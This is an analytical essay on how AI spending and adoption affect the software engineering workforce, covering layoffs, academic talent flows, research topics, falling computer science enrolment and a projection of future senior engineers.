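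If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, the $270 billion increase from 2025 to 2026 would pay for 675,000 engineers. That is equal to 39% of all software developers in the US, and almost certainly more than the four companies employ. This weakens the claim that they had to cut engineers, because a company that can spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres could also afford to keep a few thousand staff.

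Data centres reduce engineering budgets only if managers or investors treat total spending as fixed. Suppose a company can borrow at 6% and expects a return of 20% from a new data centre and 10% from rewriting its old billing system. With no limit on borrowing, the company does both, because each returns more than the loan costs. If it has promised investors a certain profit margin, it may drop the rewrite and lay off, or never hire, the engineers who would have done it.

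Microsoft and Meta have said they cut staff to free up cash for data centres, which suggests that data centres and payroll do compete for limited cash at some companies. However, companies choose which reasons to give for layoffs, and optimism about AI could cause both the spending and the cuts. A company that expects agents to write most of its code will build data centres and hire fewer engineers even if it has unlimited cash, so finding that the biggest spenders cut the most engineers would not show that the spending caused the cuts. A better test would compare companies whose AI costs rose for reasons unrelated to their plans for engineers, such as a supplier raising its prices. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence that AI spending causes cuts to engineering is only suggestive and rests mainly on companies' own statements.

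AI spending also creates work for engineers, which is one reason the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developer jobs to grow over the next decade.

### Talent leaving universities and other industries

Sanders and Schneier are mainly concerned about universities. They argue that extreme offers, such as the $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly offered one researcher, draw people away from universities who would otherwise do research out of curiosity or criticise the industry independently. They cite a 2025 study based on nearly seven million papers. It found that the most cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move from universities to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations.

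The ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't by itself show how many people leave. If one in 2,000 of the average veterans moved each year, one in 20 of the young stars would. A department could lose its most promising AI researchers at that rate with little change in its total headcount.

Overall, few computing academics are leaving for industry. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that, of those who left their posts in 2025, 39% retired, 38% moved to another university and 7.5% went to industry. The median department lost two people in total, which would mean losing someone to industry about once every seven years. Departments also drew 13% of their new hires from industry, though mostly for teaching and other jobs off the tenure track.

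The survey covers all computing academics, not just AI specialists, and it doesn't count people who never took a university job. Universities filled 360 of the 477 tenure-track posts they tried to fill. For unfilled posts of all kinds, departments cited rejected offers more than twice as often as a lack of suitable candidates. Some of the candidates who declined may have joined a frontier lab, but others probably chose another university.

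New PhDs are the other source of academic talent. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, industry hired 60.4% of new computing PhDs with known jobs in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. Over those years, the number of computer science doctorates at the departments in the survey rose by half, to 1,351. If the same shares apply to computer science, about 520 graduates took jobs outside industry in 2025, compared with about 355 in 2020. On this estimate, the AI boom has not reduced the total supply of new PhDs to universities.

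The figure for AI alone may be higher. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new doctorate holders go straight into industry, which it links to companies' large presence at AI conferences. But leaving academia was common anyway. The Hechinger Report's *A great defection threatens to empty universities and colleges* reports that nearly 70% of all doctorate recipients were already leaving higher education, and attributes recent departures to political, financial and enrolment crises. Most computer scientists don't get huge offers either. *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* (Ngo, 2026) reports that employers expected to pay new computer science PhDs an average of $121,667 in 2026, 4.2% less than the year before.

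Universities can also offer things other than money. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for jobs that let them publish. Someone with an industry offer of $300,000 might therefore accept $240,000 for the freedom to publish. That could keep many ordinary researchers in universities, but it would matter little to someone offered more than $60 million a year.

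Sanders and Schneier also doubt that paying so much for individuals advances science, because papers by larger teams tend to have more influence. The labs' reasoning could still hold, since a star may be worth a great deal for choosing what a large team works on. One of Sanders and Schneier's examples of a successful institution is Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-structure tool AlphaFold and is one of the frontier labs competing for AI researchers.

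Other industries may have lost AI specialists too. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traced moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. In every US sector it examined, AI workers who left in 2022 were more likely than other departing workers to join technology companies. The gap was largest in consumer businesses, manufacturing, health care and finance. Across the US, Europe and Southeast Asia, the 10% of firms that attracted the most AI workers hired 73% of those who moved, up from 56% in 2010.

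However, the top tenth of firms took about 83% of the non-AI workers who moved, so AI workers were less concentrated than other workers. The leading firms in AI also changed more often. In the US, 73% of the most central firms in the AI network kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the non-AI network. The data end in 2022, before the bidding for star researchers, so they can't show the effects of the latest boom. They also follow people who already had AI jobs, so they don't show how many product engineers have retrained.

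Crane and Soto's count of frontier lab staff showed that the labs are too small to leave other employers short of ordinary engineers. The labs could still do damage by hiring the few people who set a field's direction, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, and it concerns AI research more than the engineering of ordinary products.

### Research on reliability, testing and safety

The shift in research topics is much easier to measure. In *Dear researchers*, Henley asks what problems software engineering researchers have dropped to work on AI. At the field's main conference in 2025, a third of the research papers and two-thirds of the industry papers involved AI. AI was not among the ten most popular topics in a study of the field from 1992 to 2016. Henley attributes the change to incentives, since funders ask for AI proposals, universities advertise for AI researchers, and Henley's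 own AI papers get far more citations than the others.

Lu, Bao and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 (*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, 2026). AI's share of papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025, while the shares of theory and of systems research, such as work on databases and networks, shrank.

The share of papers on other subjects fell from 60% to about 45%, but the number of those papers fell only if the total grew by less than about a third. The field did grow over the period, so systems researchers may be publishing as much as before while the rest of the field publishes more.

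Researchers have also moved into AI. Of the 918,862 times that authors switched between AI, systems and theory, 54% were into AI. At most 46% were out of it, so arrivals exceeded departures by at least 70,000. But AI had a net gain in every year of the data, including years long before ChatGPT, so the latest boom can't explain the whole movement. The people most likely to switch were in mid-career and fairly well established, and some of them would probably have trained the next generation of systems researchers.

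Lu and colleagues also found a possible sign of declining expertise. Between 2017 and 2025, peer reviewers' average confidence in their reviews fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, at both AI and non-AI conferences. One explanation is that reviewers now get more papers using AI methods they don't know well. Another is that rapid growth brought in many inexperienced reviewers, which would have happened in any field growing that fast.

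None of these figures shows that software has become less reliable. Henley points to failures in 2025 at Google Cloud, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which disrupted banks, airlines and shops. These failures are a good reason to study reliability, but they are weak evidence that neglect by researchers is to blame. Research takes years to reach practice, and Henley doesn't compare the failures with those of earlier years. Engineers at cloud companies may also have known how to prevent the 2025 failures but decided that the extra protection cost too much.

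Counts of AI papers also overstate the loss, because many of these papers address an older problem too. For example, a paper on using a language model to find faults in a payment system is about testing. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI papers at software engineering conferences address reliability, testing or safety, which would be the most useful number.

Henley compares the situation to research on bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Medical researchers mostly abandoned them after the discovery of penicillin, then returned to them in the 2000s as resistance to antibiotics spread. The example can support either side, because concentrating on antibiotics was surely the right choice in the 1940s, but it meant that an alternative had been neglected when antibiotics became less effective. Lu and colleagues similarly accept that concentrating on a successful method in AI can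 be efficient, but think it uses up the variety that the next breakthrough would come from.

Brittany Johnson and Tim Menzies, whom Henley quotes, go further and call "AI overhype" dangerous. They argue that software professionals have an ethical duty to oppose exaggerated claims, but they don't measure the harm. There is strong evidence that attention has moved to AI, but no evidence that the move has damaged engineering practice.

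### Fewer students of computer science

The supply of future senior engineers depends on how many students choose computing and how many of them get a first job. Employers have cut junior hiring, according to payroll records, job adverts and comparisons of firms, although researchers disagree about how much of the cut AI caused. Enrolment in computing has now begun to fall as well.

The most recent national figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), which covers all computer and information sciences. The Clearinghouse collects records from nearly all US universities. Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science* gives the Clearinghouse's figure for the previous autumn, when computer science had the largest one-year drop in enrollment of any major since at least 2020. The Computing Research Association's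 *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the US and Canada that award PhDs.

| Group | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing students at four-year colleges | Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 | −8.1% |
| Computing students at four-year colleges | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 (preliminary) | −12.4% |
| Computing students at two-year colleges | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 (preliminary) | −12.3% |
| Graduate computing students | Autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 (preliminary) | −10.4% |
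| New computer science majors at PhD-granting departments | 2024 to 2025 | −12.9% |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees at the same departments | 2024 to 2025 | +12.8% |

The two autumn falls in computer science enrolment at four-year colleges add up to about 19%. The number of degrees still reached a record in 2025 because most of those graduates had chosen the subject during the boom. At Stanford, the number of computer science bachelor's degrees has already fallen by almost 14%, according to *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* (Bensen, 2026). At Carleton College in Minnesota, 73 final-year students are majoring in computer science, compared with 34 in the year below (MarketWatch, 2026).

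Some of these students have moved to related subjects. The number of students majoring in data science or data analytics rose from a few hundred in 2020 to more than 35,000 in autumn 2025, according to a news column quoted in Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* found that 16 of 135 departments ran their own AI bachelor's degree and 25 more were planning one. Many departments leave AI students out of the numbers they report to the survey, so a student who switches from computer science to AI can look like a loss to computing.

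In a Computing Research Association comparison that covered more departments and included computer engineering and information science, the number of new bachelor's students rose by 1.2%. The fall in 2025 was therefore mainly a move away from the traditional computer science degree. It is too early to tell whether the same is true of the steeper fall in 2026.

The decline also started from a high level. In 2025, there were still 19% more new computer science majors than in 2020, according to the Computing Research Association's *Bachelor's Programs*. The Associated Press calculated that 7.1% of recent computing graduates were unemployed, and attributed this partly to the large number of students who enrolled during the boom (*As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, 2026). The cobweb model predicts a fall in enrolment after a glut, and some decline would probably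 have happened without AI.

The Computing Research Association thinks visa and immigration problems also contributed to a fall of about 26% in the number of computer science master's students, many of whom come from abroad. Students are still interested in computing. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes how Northwestern University's department has fewer new majors but is trying to hire three more professors because so many students from other subjects want to take its classes. A psychology student with a minor in AI may be useful to an employer but probably can't replace an engineer who understands a payment system.

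### A projection of the senior workforce

An invented example gives an idea of how quickly fewer juniors would lead to fewer seniors. In it, an industry has 1,000 seniors, meaning people with at least five years' experience, at the end of 2028. Each year 5% of them retire or change career and 50 juniors reach five years' experience, so the number of seniors would normally stay the same.

Suppose firms began hiring fewer juniors in 2024, and the same share of juniors as before stay long enough to become senior. The first smaller group would reach five years' experience in 2029. A 20% cut in junior hiring would be close to the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers in exposed jobs. A 40% cut would match Raymond and Dillon's very uncertain estimate for junior software engineers at firms that bought Copilot because of a contract review.

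| Junior hiring from 2024 | Seniors in 2029 | Seniors in 2034 | Seniors in 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower for five years, then normal | 990 | 957 | 967 |
| 20% lower permanently | 990 | 947 | 914 |
| 40% lower permanently | 980 | 894 | 828 |

The number of seniors falls slowly because most of the people who will be senior in 2034 already have jobs. A permanent 20% cut in junior hiring would reduce the number of seniors by only about 9% by 2039. This delay makes the problem easy for companies to ignore, but also gives them time to respond. They could raise pay so that fewer seniors leave. If departures fell from 5% to 4% a year, the 40 juniors who still become senior each year would be enough to keep the number of seniors at 1,000.

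A permanent cut in the hiring of beginners is plausible even if employers soon change their minds. Students who started in autumn 2026 will mostly graduate around 2030. If these smaller classes produce fewer graduates, firms that want to hire more beginners may struggle to find them. But companies can recruit abroad, and people with other degrees can become engineers.

The projection may be too optimistic in treating every junior who stays for five years as a full replacement for a senior. In the experiments on learning, programmers who relied on AI to write code understood it less well, though researchers haven't followed anyone long enough to know whether this affects their careers. The shortage of expertise could therefore be larger than the shortage of senior engineers.

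The projection also doesn't estimate how many seniors companies will need. If the amount of work stayed the same, each senior's output would have to rise by 0.8% a year for 914 people in 2039 to do the work of 1,000. With the 40% cut, it would have to rise by 1.7% a year. Any growth in the amount of work would add to the required increase. These increases are small compared with the gains that some companies report from agents, so a modest lasting improvement could offset a smaller pipeline. Unlike the measured decline in beginners, the future shortage is a projection that depends heavily on its assumptions.

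### Why a smaller pipeline may not be a loss

AI may make expertise easier to share. In the Copilot trial at Microsoft, less experienced developers appeared to gain the most. An engineer who can ask an assistant how an unfamiliar system works doesn't need to interrupt a senior colleague, and a small company can get help it could never afford to hire. This weakens the argument that firms need as many experts as before, although AI doesn't help much if people use its answers without learning from them.

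AI may also increase demand for senior engineers, since someone has to decide what agents should build and check the results. Senior roles made up most of the recent growth in software job adverts, and large firms that bought Copilot hired about as many experienced software engineers as before. If so, companies would be giving seniors more work rather than crowding them out. But higher demand for seniors makes a cut in the supply of juniors more harmful, because juniors become the next seniors.

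The strongest reply to the pipeline claim is that agents are improving so fast that companies may soon need much less human expertise. If agents learn to run and repair large systems on their own before the mid-2030s, companies won't need the senior engineers they are projected to lack. Training beginners for that work would then waste their time and the companies' money, and some might suffer a lasting loss of pay, as the French workers who joined the dot-com boom did. A smaller pipeline would then be sensible, even if many of the managers who caused it in 2023 were guessing.

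Whether the drop in junior hiring is a loss depends on how much AI agents improve in the time it takes to train new senior engineers. Universities take about four years to produce a graduate, and companies take about five more to turn that graduate into a senior engineer. Agents may improve greatly by then, or they may keep failing at the parts of the job that depend on unwritten knowledge. Senior engineers' pay will probably not give an early warning of a shortage, since the smaller groups of juniors hired from 2024 won't have five years' experience until 2029.

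Companies could train too few beginners even if they forecast AI agents' abilities correctly. A firm pays to train a junior, but a competitor can hire that person away as soon as they become useful, so every firm has a reason to leave training to others. AI adds another reason by doing some of the work that used to make juniors worth hiring while they learned. IBM warned that the alternative, hiring mid-level staff from competitors, is expensive. It also stops working if competitors have stopped training people too.
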